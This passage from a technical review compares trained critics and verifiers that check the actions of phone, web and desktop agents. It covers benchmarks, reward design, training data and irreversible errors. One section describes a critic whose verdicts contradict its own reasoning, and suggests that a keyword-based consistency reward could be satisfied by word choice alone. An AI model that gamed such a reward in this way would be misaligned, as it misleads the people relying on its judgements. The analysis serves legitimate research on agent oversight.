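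Wanyan and colleagues also measured efficiency as the share of tasks that the agent finished in fewer steps with a critic than without one. They counted only tasks that had the same outcome either way. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the policy, the share was 31.8% for GUI-Critic-R1, 26.1% for GPT-4o judging before the action and 18.3% for GPT-4o judging after it. With GPT-4o as the policy, the shares were 46.2%, 43.1% and 31.6%, in the same order. Judging before the action has a built-in advantage on this measure, because the agent never has to undo a rejected action.

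The efficiency measure leaves out the share of tasks that took more steps, the number of steps saved, and the time the critic spends writing. It can also favour a critic that lowers the success rate. As a critic, the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B reduced GPT-4o's success rate from 23.9% to 16.9% but scored 32.4% on efficiency. That was slightly higher than the score for GPT-4o judging after the action, which had raised the success rate.

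Later tests with stronger policies were less favourable to GUI-Critic-R1. Lee, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents*, tested it on WebArenaLitev2, AndroidLab and WindowsAgentArena. It raised Qwen3-VL-32B's average success rate from 31.0% to 32.4%, with the improvement coming mostly from phone tasks and a little from the web. It lowered Gemini-3-Flash's average from 41.4% to 36.1%. GUI-Critic-R1 was trained only on phone tasks, which could explain poor advice on websites and Windows. But it also lowered Gemini-3-Flash's success rate on AndroidLab's phone tasks, from 58.0% to 53.6%, so unfamiliar software can't be the whole explanation.

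### When the reasons contradict the verdict

A critic trained with rewards can learn to give the right verdict for reasons that don't support it. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) encountered this in *OS-Oracle* while training OS-Oracle-7B, a critic for phones, websites and desktops. It starts from the same base model as GUI-Critic-R1 and also goes through supervised training and then GRPO, but with about 310,000 examples. It writes a critique, then answers Yes or No to whether the action contributes to the task.

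With ordinary GRPO, the verdict sometimes contradicted the critique. In one case, the task was to record an audio clip, and the agent proposed pressing "Get started" on the recording app's welcome screen. The critique described this as a mistake and recommended going back, but the verdict was Yes, approving the action.

The reward depends only on the verdict and the answer's layout, so a correctly laid-out answer with the right verdict earns full marks even if its critique contradicts that verdict. This would hardly matter in a system that only ranks actions. But a policy that has to revise its action also uses the critique, and a No verdict with a favorable critique gives it conflicting advice.

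Wu and colleagues therefore added a reward for consistency. A program counts the words and phrases in the critique that appear on a favourable list, such as "relevant" and "valid", and on an unfavourable one, such as "incorrect" and "error". If the favourable ones are more numerous, the program classifies the critique as a Yes. If the unfavourable ones are, it classifies it as a No. In a tie, a separate language model reads the critique and decides. The consistency term is 1 if this classification matches the critic's verdict, and the full reward is

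R = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.05 × format + 0.05 × consistency

A correct verdict with a contradictory critique now gets a reward of 0.95 instead of 1, while a wrong verdict with a matching critique gets 0.1. Accuracy still has the largest effect on the reward, but among answers with the right verdict, GRPO favours those whose critique agrees with it.

As intended, the change raised agreement between critique and verdict, from 90.5% to 99.6% on 738 test examples. The accuracy of the verdicts did not improve in this direct comparison, going from 66.1% to 65.3%, a difference of six examples. A small gain is still possible, because the finished critic scores 68.0% on the same examples elsewhere in the paper, and Wu and colleagues do not explain the difference.

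The 99.6% figure probably overstates how dependable the critiques are. Wu and colleagues measured agreement with the same procedure that supplied the reward, so the critic could score well partly by learning to use words from the right list. Critiques can also be consistent but false, because a critic that misreads the screen can describe it wrongly and then draw the logical conclusion from that description. The reward is useful because it removes contradictory messages to the policy, but about a third of the verdicts were still wrong.

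### Up to three retries

In live use, OS-Oracle-7B reviews each proposed action before it runs. If the verdict is No, the policy has to propose another action, up to a maximum of three attempts, after which execution proceeds. This limit prevents the critic from blocking the agent indefinitely, but it also means that a rejected action can still run.

The supplement to *OS-Oracle* reports results for three critics with two policies. The policies are UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model built to operate screens, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a larger general-purpose model.

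| Policy and benchmark | No critic | OS-Oracle-7B | GUI-Critic-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, OSWorld | 29.2% | 31.0% | 24.2% | 28.5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, AndroidWorld | 31.6% | 33.6% | 31.0% | 30.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, OSWorld | 5.0% | 11.6% | 5.8% | 4.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, AndroidWorld | 22.4% | 31.9% | 29.4% | 24.0% |

With OS-Oracle-7B, UI-TARS completed about seven more tasks on OSWorld and two more on AndroidWorld. GPT-4o's losses were just as small. Success rates on AndroidWorld can vary by more than this from run to run, as V-Droid's did, so these differences are weak evidence of benefit or harm. GUI-Critic-R1's five-point loss on OSWorld is stronger evidence of harm, and it is consistent with the critic's lack of desktop training.

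Wu and colleagues, like Wanyan and colleagues, attribute GPT-4o's poor performance to a lack of knowledge about interfaces. Their two examples show opposite mistakes. In the first, the agent proposed selecting the text in a file-name field before typing a new name. GPT-4o rejected this useful action because it judged the text to be already selected. In the second, the task was to create a calendar event for 17:00, and the agent was about to confirm 18:00. GPT-4o approved the action on the grounds that "a concrete time" was selected, whereas OS-Oracle-7B identified the wrong hour.

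The gains with Qwen2.5-VL-72B were much larger, at 6.6 points on OSWorld and 9.5 on AndroidWorld. Wu and colleagues argue that UI-TARS follows instructions poorly and so often can't use the critic's feedback, while a general-purpose model can. This is credible, because models trained narrowly to produce clicks have had less training in acting on criticism. Another likely reason is that Qwen2.5-VL-72B made more mistakes on its own, particularly on OSWorld, which gave the critic more to correct. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

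The table lists AndroidWorld scores for Qwen2.5-VL-72B of 29.4% with GUI-Critic-R1 as the critic and 24.0% with GPT-4o as the critic. Wanyan and colleagues reported those same scores for a different policy, GPT-4o, and reported 27.6% and 22.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The supplement may have copied the wrong figures, in which case OS-Oracle-7B's lead over GUI-Critic-R1 would be 4.3 points rather than 2.5.

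### Whether the explanation earns its cost

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *GAIA*, argue that a judge doesn't need to write a critique. They consider whether an action is correct to be an intuitive yes-or-no question, on which long reasoning can be slower and less effective. Their judge outputs one word, "correct" or "wrong", with a probability. The policy samples eight actions, and the system executes the one the judge marks "correct" with the highest probability.

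On AndroidControl, with only the overall goal as instruction, using the judge raised the share of steps that UI-TARS-1.5-7B got right from 55.8% to 64.5%. A second round of training, with new examples gathered under the judge's guidance, brought it to 65.6%. These figures measure single recorded steps rather than completed tasks, but they show that a trained judge can be useful without explaining anything. In Song and colleagues' mathematics experiments, by contrast, models judged more reliably when they wrote out their reasons. Those models had no special training as judges, which may account for the difference.

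The argument for explanations is strongest when every candidate action is bad. Lee and colleagues point out that a click can land on any pixel, so a policy may produce several candidates that all miss the target. Scores can then identify the least bad candidate but don't help the policy find the target, whereas a critique that names the fault might.

Lee and colleagues' own results show that this does not happen automatically. They tested the same untrained 8-billion-parameter model in two separate roles, scoring two candidate actions and writing a critique that allowed one revision, so both methods called the policy at most twice per step. The Qwen3-VL-32B policy averaged 31.0% alone, 32.4% or 29.7% with scoring, depending on the prompt, and 29.2% with critiques. The Gemini-3-Flash policy averaged 41.4% alone, 41.0% or 40.9% with scoring, and 39.9% with critiques. Critiques from a 32-billion-parameter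 model did better, at 32.5% and 41.2%, but still added little or nothing over the policy alone.

A written reason is not valuable in itself. Neither Wanyan and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues compared their critic with a version that returned only the verdict and let the policy try again, so it is unclear how much of their improvement came from the explanations and how much from a second attempt.

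### Judging one action or comparing two

Wu and colleagues designed OS-Oracle-7B to judge each action by itself because, they argue, a judge that compares two actions has to prefer one even if neither would help. If the policy's two proposals for renaming a recording are Delete and Share, a judge that considers them separately can answer No to both.

This is a good objection to a judge that receives two actions and picks one, but it applies less well to training on pairs. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, distinguishes judges by how they are used as well as by their training loss. V-Droid's verifier was trained on pairs, but it scores each action separately when the agent is running, so it can give low scores to both Delete and Share.

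But a low score has no fixed meaning in V-Droid, because its loss compares only actions on the same screen. A good action might score 1 and a bad one 0 on one screen, while on another the good action scores 6 and the bad one 5, so no single threshold would separate good from bad on both. OS-Oracle's training compares each verdict with a label, so Yes is supposed to mean the same thing on every screen.

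This is less of a problem for V-Droid because its list usually contains at least one sensible action to rank first, even if that is only going back. A policy that proposes only a few actions may not include a sensible one. If it proposes just one, the verifier has to judge that action without comparing it to others.

A model that compares two candidates directly can pick up subtle differences between them. But the survey notes that such preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Comparing every pair also takes more computation, since fifty actions require 1,225 comparisons but only 50 separate scores. V-Droid compares actions during training and scores them individually afterwards, which gives it some of the benefit of comparison with less computation.

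There is little experimental evidence on which kind of training produces the better judge. Dai and colleagues compared three versions of an 8-billion-parameter model, each trained on data from 1,100 steps. The pairwise verifier completed 47.4% of AndroidWorld tasks, a model trained to choose from the whole list completed 35.8%, and a model trained to write the action completed 27.4%. They did not include a verifier trained on single actions labelled right or wrong, so their results don't show that the pairwise loss caused the gap.

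Dai and colleagues give two reasons for training on pairs. The first is that it multiplies the data, because a step with 50 available actions yields 49 pairs. This is no advantage over judging actions singly, since the same step would yield 50 single examples, one right and 49 wrong. Their second reason is more persuasive. When they used an untrained GPT-4 as the verifier, it often gave high scores to several actions or low scores to all of them. Training on pairs directly widens the gap between the right action's score and the scores of the wrong ones, which is what a ranking needs. Wu and colleagues did not train a pairwise version of OS-Oracle, so their preference also rests on argument rather than a test.

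Judging each action on its own seems better for a critic that has to approve or reject whatever the policy proposes, while training on pairs suits a verifier that ranks a full list. The main benefit of judging actions individually is that it can show when none of the proposals is good, but current systems make little use of this. If the judge in *GAIA* marks all eight candidates as wrong, the system still executes the first one. OS-Oracle's loop also goes ahead with a rejected action once the attempts run out. If the policy kept proposing Delete for the audio recording, both systems could reject it every time and still execute it.

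## Where examples of wrong actions come from

A judge needs examples of wrong actions to learn when to reject one, but such examples are scarce. Public collections of recorded tasks mostly show people doing the tasks correctly. Agents make plenty of mistakes, but someone has to find them. As *OS-Oracle* points out, an agent that completes a task may have taken useless steps, and when an agent fails, it is hard to tell which step caused the failure. The outcome of an episode is therefore a poor label for its individual steps.

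The developers of the judges below found five ways around the shortage. Four of these judges have already appeared, including Lee and colleagues' critic, HIVIG. The fifth is GUI-Shepherd, which Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained on labels from people.

| Judge | Source of the wrong actions | Why they count as wrong | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Droid | All the other actions on the screen | The right action was a different one | 110,000 pairs |
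| GUI-Critic-R1 | A small model's own proposals | Rules and GPT-4o both reject them | About 11,000 examples, right and wrong |
| OS-Oracle-7B | Correct steps that fixed rules alter | Each rule is meant to produce an error | About 151,000 wrong actions |
| HIVIG | Correct steps that a model alters | The model aims for a specific error, and a filter checks it | 16,000 wrong actions |
| GUI-Shepherd | Actions that agents performed | People judge them wrong | About 26,000 wrong actions |

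### Using the rest of the screen

Dai and colleagues collect examples of wrong actions for V-Droid with almost no extra work. Once they know the right action on a screen, they treat all the others on the list as wrong. At about 50 actions per screen, the 110,000 pairs come from only about 2,200 screens, so they are less varied than the total suggests.

Someone still has to identify the right action at each step. Dai and colleagues split this work between people and V-Droid. They took task instructions from public datasets, added others that a language model wrote from app-store descriptions, and ran the tasks on emulated phones. In the first round, people chose every action from V-Droid's list. This took about four minutes per task, or five hours in total, and produced 9,000 pairs.

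From the second round on, the latest verifier carried out the tasks and people corrected it. To find the doubtful steps, Dai and colleagues calculated the entropy of the verifier's scores:

E = −Σ s(a) log s(a)

Here s(a) is the score of action a, and the sum covers every action on the screen. Entropy is low when one action scores much higher than the rest and high when several have similar scores. For two actions whose scores add up to 1, entropy is 0.20 at 0.95 and 0.05, and 0.69 at 0.5 and 0.5. If the entropy was too high, a person reviewed the steps around that point and supplied the right action, and the agent continued until it completed the task.

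Dai and colleagues measured how often entropy correctly predicted whether the agent's step was right, using the median as the dividing line. The accuracy was 0.51 in the second round, about the same as tossing a coin, then 0.76 in the third and 0.71 in the fourth. Even in the fourth round, about a fifth of the steps with below-median entropy were wrong. The finished labels are probably more accurate than that, because the agent had to complete each task and many uncorrected mistakes would have prevented it.

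This arrangement reduced human work to about one minute per task. The collection grew from 9,000 pairs to 27,000, then 55,000 and then 110,000, covering more than 90 apps. V-Droid's success rate on AndroidWorld rose with each round, from 15.0% to 37.5%, 47.4% and 59.5%.

### Collecting a weak model's mistakes

Many of V-Droid's wrong actions have nothing to do with the task, and an agent would rarely propose them. To collect mistakes that agents really make, Wanyan and colleagues took correct steps from four public datasets, had Qwen2.5-VL-7B propose actions on the same screens, and used fixed rules to pick out the wrong proposals. They used the recorded action as the suggested correction. They then had GPT-4o judge every example and kept only those where its judgment matched the label.

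Wanyan and colleagues also had models write a critique of each action without seeing its label, and kept the reasoning only if it led to the right verdict and suggestion. They worried that a model that already knew the answer would write a justification for it instead of working it out.

When Wanyan and colleagues replaced the realistic mistakes with random actions, the accuracy of the critic's verdicts fell from 69.2% to 50.5%, below the 54.9% the model scored before any training. The share of suggestions that matched the recorded action fell from 52.4% to 1.2%, compared with 43.1% for the untrained model. A drop that large suggests that something broader went wrong in that training run, so the comparison may exaggerate the harm done by random mistakes. Some harm still makes sense, because a critic can reject most random actions as irrelevant, which prepares it poorly for judging plausible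 mistakes.

The GPT-4o filter mattered much less. Without it, accuracy was 67.2%, or about 13 fewer correct verdicts out of 656. GPT-4o's own verdicts were right only 66.0% of the time on this test, so it is not a very reliable filter. The filter also discards real mistakes that GPT-4o misses, and a specialised critic would be most useful on those.

### Turning correct steps into errors

OS-Oracle-7B's training data avoids the need to judge each action, because fixed rules turn correct steps into errors of four types:

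- **Operation failure** means missing a small change on the screen, or the lack of one. The rules insert typing before the click that activates the text field, repeat a click that has already worked, or add scrolling at the end of a page.
- **Inefficient error state recovery** means failing to back out of a wrong screen. The rules find another recording with a similar screen and insert its next step, so that the agent ends up somewhere it should not be. Every action except going back then counts as wrong.
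- **Mistimed task termination** means stopping too early or too late. The rules cut a recording short and declare the task finished, or add unnecessary actions to a complete recording.
- **Inaccurate element localization** means doing the right kind of action on the wrong element. A program detects the elements on the screen, divides the screen into quarters and picks at most one wrong element from each.

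GPT-4o then explains each error. It is told the type and cause in advance, which is the practice Wanyan and colleagues avoided.

To test the rules, Wu and colleagues trained two critics by supervised learning, each on 50,000 correct and 50,000 wrong actions. Both critics had the same correct actions, but one critic's wrong actions came from the rules, while GPT-4o had labelled the other's as wrong. The table also gives F1, which combines the share of a critic's approved actions that were correct with the share of correct actions it approved. About half of the 738 test actions were correct, so accuracy and F1 together give a rough estimate of each critic's catch rate, the share of wrong actions it rejected.

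| Wrong actions used in training | Accuracy | F1 | Estimated catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 58.3% | 66.2% | 35% |
| Labelled by GPT-4o | 55.4% | 67.3% | 19% |
| Made by the rules | 60.0% | 69.4% | 30% |

The rule-made errors were clearly better training data than the ones GPT-4o labelled, but the critic trained on them judged only 13 more examples correctly than the untrained model. The estimates also suggest that it gained by approving more of the right actions and caught slightly fewer of the wrong ones, which is disappointing because the data was meant to teach it what errors look like.

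Wu and colleagues blame noise in GPT-4o's labels. Such noise can be much worse when few steps are wrong. Suppose 950 out of 1,000 steps are right, and a labeller correctly judges 86% of the right steps and 86% of the wrong ones. It will label 43 of the 50 wrong steps as wrong, along with 133 of the right ones. About three quarters of its "wrong" examples would be correct actions.

For HIVIG, Lee and colleagues had a model, Qwen3-VL-32B, decide how to spoil each correct step. It chose the most suitable of 12 error types and rewrote the action to match. Five types concern what is on the screen:

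- a click that narrowly misses its target
- a target that does not exist
- a search for something already visible
- scrolling the wrong way or too little
- a command that does not match the stated intention

The other seven concern the choice or form of the action:

- misjudging whether the task is finished
- skipping a necessary earlier step
- misunderstanding a label or icon
- ignoring a condition in the request
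- writing a malformed command
- taking a needlessly long route
- acting before the screen is ready

A model can create wrong actions that fit the situation better than those made by a fixed rule, but they are less certain to be wrong. In a check of 50 randomly chosen steps, three of the researchers tried to tell the correct action from the altered one. Their majority choice matched the original label 72.3% of the time and the decision of HIVIG's automatic filter 76.6% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Lee and colleagues consider this good support for the filter, but the reviewers still disagreed with it in almost a quarter of cases. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because the reviewers saw only the screen and the instruction. A needless repetition, for example, is hard to recognise without the earlier actions.

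Another weakness is that nobody executed the altered actions. For a correct step, the recording includes the next screen, so the annotating model can describe what changed. When Lee and colleagues had it predict the change without that screen, the success rate of the Qwen3-VL-32B agent with HIVIG on WebArenaLitev2 fell from 25.3% to 20.8%. An altered step has no next screen, so the training text describes an assumed outcome that fits the error type, such as no change after a click on empty space.

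### Asking people

Chen and colleagues had an in-house team label actions that agents had performed. Half of the 52,000 examples came from agents working through whole tasks in AndroidWorld, and half from single steps on screens from AndroidControl, which cover a wider range of apps. The annotators marked whether each action helped or hindered the task, and Chen and colleagues dropped the cases marked "unsure". GPT-4o wrote only the explanations.

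They trained judges on labels from different sources and used each judge to choose among an agent's proposed actions, to see whether human labels were worth the cost.

| Source of labels | Accuracy of labels | Accuracy of judge | AndroidWorld success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | | | 32.8% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 86% | 86.3% | 33.6% |
| GPT-4o, improved prompt | 92% | 89.7% | 34.4% |
| People | 98% | 94.9% | 36.2% |

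Better labels produced a more accurate judge. The effect on completed tasks is less certain, because the three judges added only about one, two and four tasks. Half of the training data came from AndroidWorld, so the benefit could be smaller in unfamiliar apps. Human experts decided which labels were accurate, so the 98% for people partly measures how well people agree.

GPT-4o's labels did no visible harm here, unlike in *OS-Oracle*, possibly because agents make many more mistakes than the people in public recordings, so fewer of the actions labelled "wrong" are false alarms. Chen and colleagues also trained on equal numbers of right and wrong actions.

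### When several actions are right

Suppose an app lets a user rename a recording either by long-pressing it or by opening its menu, but a demonstration shows only one route. V-Droid's method would label the other route wrong, and Wanyan and colleagues acknowledge that their rules can also penalise correct actions. OS-Oracle's rules can also mislabel correct actions when they swap one element for another or treat going back as the only way to recover.

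This matters less for a verifier that ranks actions. If V-Droid learns to score the long press above the menu, it still selects an action that works. A critic trained on the same label may reject the menu, much as GUI-Critic-R1 rejected a workable route to the Bluetooth setting.

People can accept both routes, so Wu and colleagues used human labels for their test set even though they had produced their training data with rules. But human labelling still leaves some bias. Chen and colleagues dropped the "unsure" cases, which makes the labels cleaner but gives the judge fewer borderline actions to learn from.

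### Errors that cannot be undone

None of the five datasets has a separate category for irreversible errors. The error types in *OS-Oracle* and HIVIG describe how the agent went wrong, so a click that misses its target belongs to the same type whether it lands on empty space or on a Delete button.

V-Droid's data probably has the broadest coverage, because Delete becomes a wrong example whenever it is on the list and the right action is something else. But training gives a wrong Delete no more weight than a harmless tap on the wrong tab. The self-correcting pairs don't solve this either. Dai and colleagues build them from a fixed table that matches each action with its reverse, such as clearing a field after typing in it, so the pairs can't cover actions that have no reverse, such as sending a message.

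In OS-Oracle's data, Delete appears as a wrong target only if the sampling happens to select it. GUI-Critic-R1 and GUI-Shepherd learn only from the irreversible mistakes that agents happened to make. Filtering may also have removed some of these, since an annotator would mark "unsure" the sort of action that might or might not open a confirmation dialog, such as pressing Delete. So probably none of these judges, except perhaps V-Droid's, was trained on many irreversible errors.

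Developers could deliberately add more examples of wrong actions. A program could search recorded screens for buttons such as Delete, Send and Pay, and pair each one with a task for which pressing it would be wrong. The data would also need tasks for which pressing the button is right, or the judge might learn to always reject it. Developers could test these actions on an emulated phone, restoring it after each test, to see which take effect immediately and which require confirmation.

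## What the judge sees: click positions and past steps

Good training examples don't help a critic catch an error that its input hides. Critics for screen agents can miss two kinds of error for this reason. A critic may read the agent's description of a click, such as "open the folder", and approve the click even though it would land on something else. It may also approve repeating an action that just failed, because nothing in its input makes the failure clear. Lee and colleagues designed HIVIG to address both problems.

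### Descriptions and coordinates that disagree

A policy that works from screenshots usually describes its next action in a sentence, then outputs a command with pixel coordinates. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the sentence described the correct action, clicking the Sales menu, but the coordinates fell on the neighbouring Catalog icon. GUI-Critic-R1 predicted a successful result and approved the click.

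Grounding means matching a described target to its position on the screen. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how screen agents fail, counts a click that misses a correctly named target as a grounding error rather than a planning error.

In *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how often an agent's reasoning is right while its action is wrong. They had a separate model read the reasoning, the screenshot and the history, and work out which action the reasoning implied. They compared the implied action and the agent's actual action with the recorded correct action. For UI-TARS models on AndroidControl, the share of steps with right reasoning and a wrong action fell with model size but was still above 10% for the largest model, which has 72 billion parameters.

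That share includes errors other than misplaced clicks. It may also be somewhat too high, because the separate model had access to the screen and might have inferred the right action when the reasoning was vague. Still, a critic that relies on the description would approve many of these actions. It could also reject good actions, because agents sometimes take the right action after wrong reasoning.

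One remedy is to draw the click on the screenshot. *GUI-Actor* (2025) puts a hollow red circle at the proposed position and has a small model answer True or False before the click runs. *GUI-Lens* (2026) has the model that located the target check its own marked point. *AdaGround* (2026) also uses a red circle for checking, and it draws a red cross on any rejected spot so that the next attempt can avoid it.

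These systems check whether a point matches an instruction such as "click Sales", but not whether Sales is the right menu for the task. If the agent had wrongly decided to delete something, an accurate click on Delete would still pass.

GUI-Critic-R1 judges the action against the task, and Wanyan and colleagues' instructions for it also specify a translucent red circle at the position of a click. Lee and colleagues' criticism that earlier critics lack visual grounding therefore needs some qualification. Their description of their own test doesn't mention the circle, but if they kept it, the Sales example shows that a critic can receive the position and still follow the sentence.

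Wanyan and colleagues' live test was also unlikely to expose this weakness. The agent they tested, M3A, selects elements by number, so its clicks should rarely miss the element it has chosen. The policies that Lee and colleagues tested produce raw coordinates instead.

*Reflect, Revise, Reuse* (2026) takes a stricter approach and withholds the agent's thoughts and plans from its verifier, which runs after execution. The verifier receives only the task, the screenshots and a log of bare commands, so a plausible explanation can't mislead it. But a judge that never receives the words "Sales menu" also can't detect that the click contradicts them. As a compromise, HIVIG hides the description in 30% of the training examples for its critiques and shows it in live use.

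### Actions that have already failed

Agents, at least small ones, often repeat failed actions. *BrowserForge* (2026) examined 100 runs of its own web agent and found that in 29 of them the agent clicked the same spot four or more times while the page did not change.

A judge that sees only the current screen can't recognise this pattern, because the tenth attempt looks just like the first. GUI-Critic-R1 receives a written record of earlier actions, but that record may not show whether a click worked. In another of Lee and colleagues' examples, an agent trying to open a route planner on a map site clicked in the wrong place. GUI-Critic-R1 labelled the action correct, and the agent went on to repeat the useless click.

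Wanyan and colleagues acknowledge that their critic, GUI-Critic-R1, works from one screenshot and a text history, and they suggest giving it a sequence of screenshots. *StainFlow* (2026), which used the critic to reward an agent in training, says it tends to misjudge steps that depend on evidence from much earlier. For example, if a task requires copying a price from one app to another, the second app's screen doesn't show whether the agent typed the right price.

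Simple counters can catch the most obvious repetition without a trained model. In *VLAA-GUI* (2026), an agent that has performed the same action twice with no visible change must switch to another way of interacting, such as a menu instead of a keyboard shortcut. If the same screen appears three times without progress, the agent must change its whole strategy. Counters take little compute and are robust to misleading input, but they don't record which parts of the task the agent has completed.

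### How HIVIG reviews a step

HIVIG uses one critic for two jobs, summarising progress and judging actions. Lee and colleagues started from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, an open model that reads images, and trained it on 20,000 examples of summaries and 32,000 of critiques. At each step:

1. The critic compares the screenshots from before and after the last action. It updates a running summary of what the agent has achieved and notes what the last action did.
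2. The policy reads the summary and proposes an action.
3. If the action has a position on the screen, HIVIG marks it on the screenshot, with a red X for a click.
4. The critic names whatever lies directly under the centre of the X, checks the neighbouring elements, and compares the result with the policy's description.
5. The critic predicts in words how the screen will change and considers whether the change would help with the task.
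6. If the critic rates the action "Good", the device executes it. If the rating is "Bad", the critic names one of 12 error types and explains the problem, and the policy revises its action.

The summary includes results as well as actions. For example, an entry might record that the agent opened the Downloads folder and found an empty subfolder, which a list of clicks would not show.

The policy receives this summary, while the critic judges each action from the marked screenshot and a list of past steps. HIVIG therefore deals with repeated failures mainly by giving the policy the summary before it chooses an action, and less by making the critic better at rejecting repeats.

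HIVIG's feedback also differs from that of GUI-Critic-R1, which names a better action. HIVIG's critic explains what would happen and which interface rule the action breaks, then leaves the policy to find the correction. This avoids sending the policy to a wrong button the critic picked, but the policy must be able to work out the right one.

The critic judges only one proposal per step, so a revised action runs without review. If a policy replaced a harmless mistake with a press of Delete, HIVIG would not catch it.

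### Results with two policies

Lee and colleagues tested HIVIG with Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemini-3-Flash on 154 web tasks from WebArenaLitev2, 138 phone tasks from AndroidLab and 145 desktop tasks from WindowsAgentArena. They compared it with four other methods:

- **OpenCUA** and **SE-WSM** are the two score-based judges. The policy proposes two actions, and the judge picks the one with the higher score.
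- **CGI** is a prompt that asks a model to critique an action's contribution, feasibility and efficiency. Lee and colleagues ran it with an 8-billion-parameter and a 32-billion-parameter model.
- **GUI-Critic-R1** is the trained phone critic.

The success rates with Qwen3-VL-32B as the policy were as follows.

| Judge | Web | Phone | Desktop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 44.2% | 35.7% | 31.0% |
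| OpenCUA | 14.9% | 47.1% | 35.2% | 32.4% |
| SE-WSM | 11.7% | 45.7% | 31.6% | 29.7% |
| CGI (32B) | 16.9% | 46.9% | 33.7% | 32.5% |
| CGI (8B) | 12.3% | 44.2% | 31.0% | 29.2% |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | 13.6% | 49.3% | 34.4% | 32.4% |
| HIVIG | 25.3% | 51.5% | 38.0% | 38.3% |

With Gemini-3-Flash, the stronger policy, they were:

| Judge | Web | Phone | Desktop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 58.0% | 35.8% | 41.4% |
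| OpenCUA | 29.9% | 57.2% | 35.8% | 41.0% |
| SE-WSM | 30.5% | 57.2% | 35.1% | 40.9% |
| CGI (32B) | 29.9% | 55.8% | 37.9% | 41.2% |
| CGI (8B) | 26.6% | 55.1% | 37.9% | 39.9% |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | 22.1% | 53.6% | 32.5% | 36.1% |
| HIVIG | 45.5% | 61.6% | 44.2% | 50.4% |

HIVIG had the highest success rate in every column. Its largest gain was on the web with Gemini-3-Flash as the policy, where the agent completed about 23 more tasks. Much of Gemini-3-Flash's desktop gain came from office software, where HIVIG raised success from 4.7% to 23.3% and no other method got above 4.7%.

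Lee and colleagues repeated the Qwen3-VL-32B tests, and the averages over three runs were similar. Web success rose from 12.6% to 25.5% and phone success from 44.4% to 51.9%. Desktop success rose only slightly, from 35.1% to 36.7%. The Gemini-3-Flash results come from single runs, so a difference of a few tasks means little.

None of the earlier methods raised Gemini-3-Flash's average. GUI-Critic-R1 lowered it by 5.3 points, which is unlikely to be pure chance because scores fell on all three benchmarks. On the web, the loss was 13 tasks, nearly all on GitLab and the administration pages of an online shop. Success on the administration pages fell from 25.7% to 8.6%.

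With a stronger policy, a critic also has fewer errors to catch and more good actions to reject by mistake. HIVIG's critic seems to avoid mistaken rejections by rejecting very little. On the human-labelled test from *OS-Oracle*, it rejected only 1.9% of the right actions but also accepted most of the wrong ones.

### Do scores leave the agent stuck?

Lee and colleagues say the score-based judges did poorly because scoring can't help when every candidate is bad, such as when two clicks both miss the Sales menu. The argument is sound, but this experiment is a weak test of it because the judges had only two candidates to choose from. If a policy has a 30% chance of proposing a right action and each attempt is independent, at least one of two candidates is right 51% of the time, compared with 94% for eight. Real attempts tend to repeat the same mistake, so the benefit of eight would be smaller.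 Even so, the judge in *GAIA*, which chose from eight candidates, raised the share of correct steps.

Lee and colleagues also reimplemented the score-based judges, adapting prompts from OpenCUA and SE-WSM for their untrained model. OpenCUA's prompt was meant for a much stronger model that annotated training data. CGI had no special training here either, and GUI-Critic-R1 was outside its domain on two of the three benchmarks. The live comparison omits OS-Oracle-7B, which was trained on all three kinds of device. The tables are good evidence that HIVIG helps, but weaker evidence that critiques beat scores.

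An agent can also stay stuck after written feedback. *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) studies agents small enough to run locally. When Lee and Choi told one of them, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, that it was in a loop, it repeated exactly the same action 61.5% of the time. When they sampled four actions at such a point, all four were different in 47.7% of cases and identical in only 8.4%. The agent could often produce an alternative but didn't choose it after reading the feedback.

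Lee and Choi's system therefore removes the candidates that match the loop and has the agent choose from the rest. It also lets the agent declare a task finished only if every sampled action is to declare it finished. Together, the two rules raised success on OSWorld from 35.3% to 38.8%, averaged over five runs. Forbidding the repeated action may work better for a small policy than explaining why the action is wrong, though larger policies, such as those Lee and colleagues used, may make better use of criticism.

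### How much of the gain comes from judging

Lee and colleagues ran each of HIVIG's two jobs alone on WebArenaLitev2. They also timed 20 of the tasks with Qwen3-VL-32B as the policy.

| Version | Time per step | Success with Qwen3-VL-32B | Success with Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge or summary | 8.2 s | 13.5% | 30.0% |
| Critique only | 15.2 s | 21.4% | 35.1% |
| Summary only | 11.5 s | 23.4% | 42.9% |
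| Both | 17.4 s | 25.3% | 45.5% |

The success rates without help differ from those in the main comparison by half a point, or about one task, and Lee and colleagues don't explain why.

The summary alone provides more than four fifths of the total gain with either policy. It gives the policy a record of what has happened so far, which leads to better proposals, but it doesn't judge those proposals. Most of HIVIG's web improvement is therefore evidence for better memory, not for checking actions before they run.

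The critique helps on its own, particularly with Qwen3-VL-32B, which gained 7.9 points from it. But many of the tasks it helps complete are also completed with the summary alone. When the critique is added to the summary, Qwen3-VL-32B completes only three more of the 154 tasks, and Gemini-3-Flash only four more. Some tasks were solved with one part but not the other, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that the two correct different errors. That is plausible, but some of these differences may be random variation between runs.

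The unaided policies already had a full list of their past actions, plus the last four screenshots for Qwen3-VL-32B and the last two for Gemini-3-Flash. So the summary probably helps by recording what those actions achieved. Writing it doesn't seem to require much training. When Lee and colleagues had the untrained 8-billion-parameter model write the summaries and kept a trained critic for the critiques, Qwen3-VL-32B succeeded on 24.7% of tasks, one task fewer than with HIVIG.

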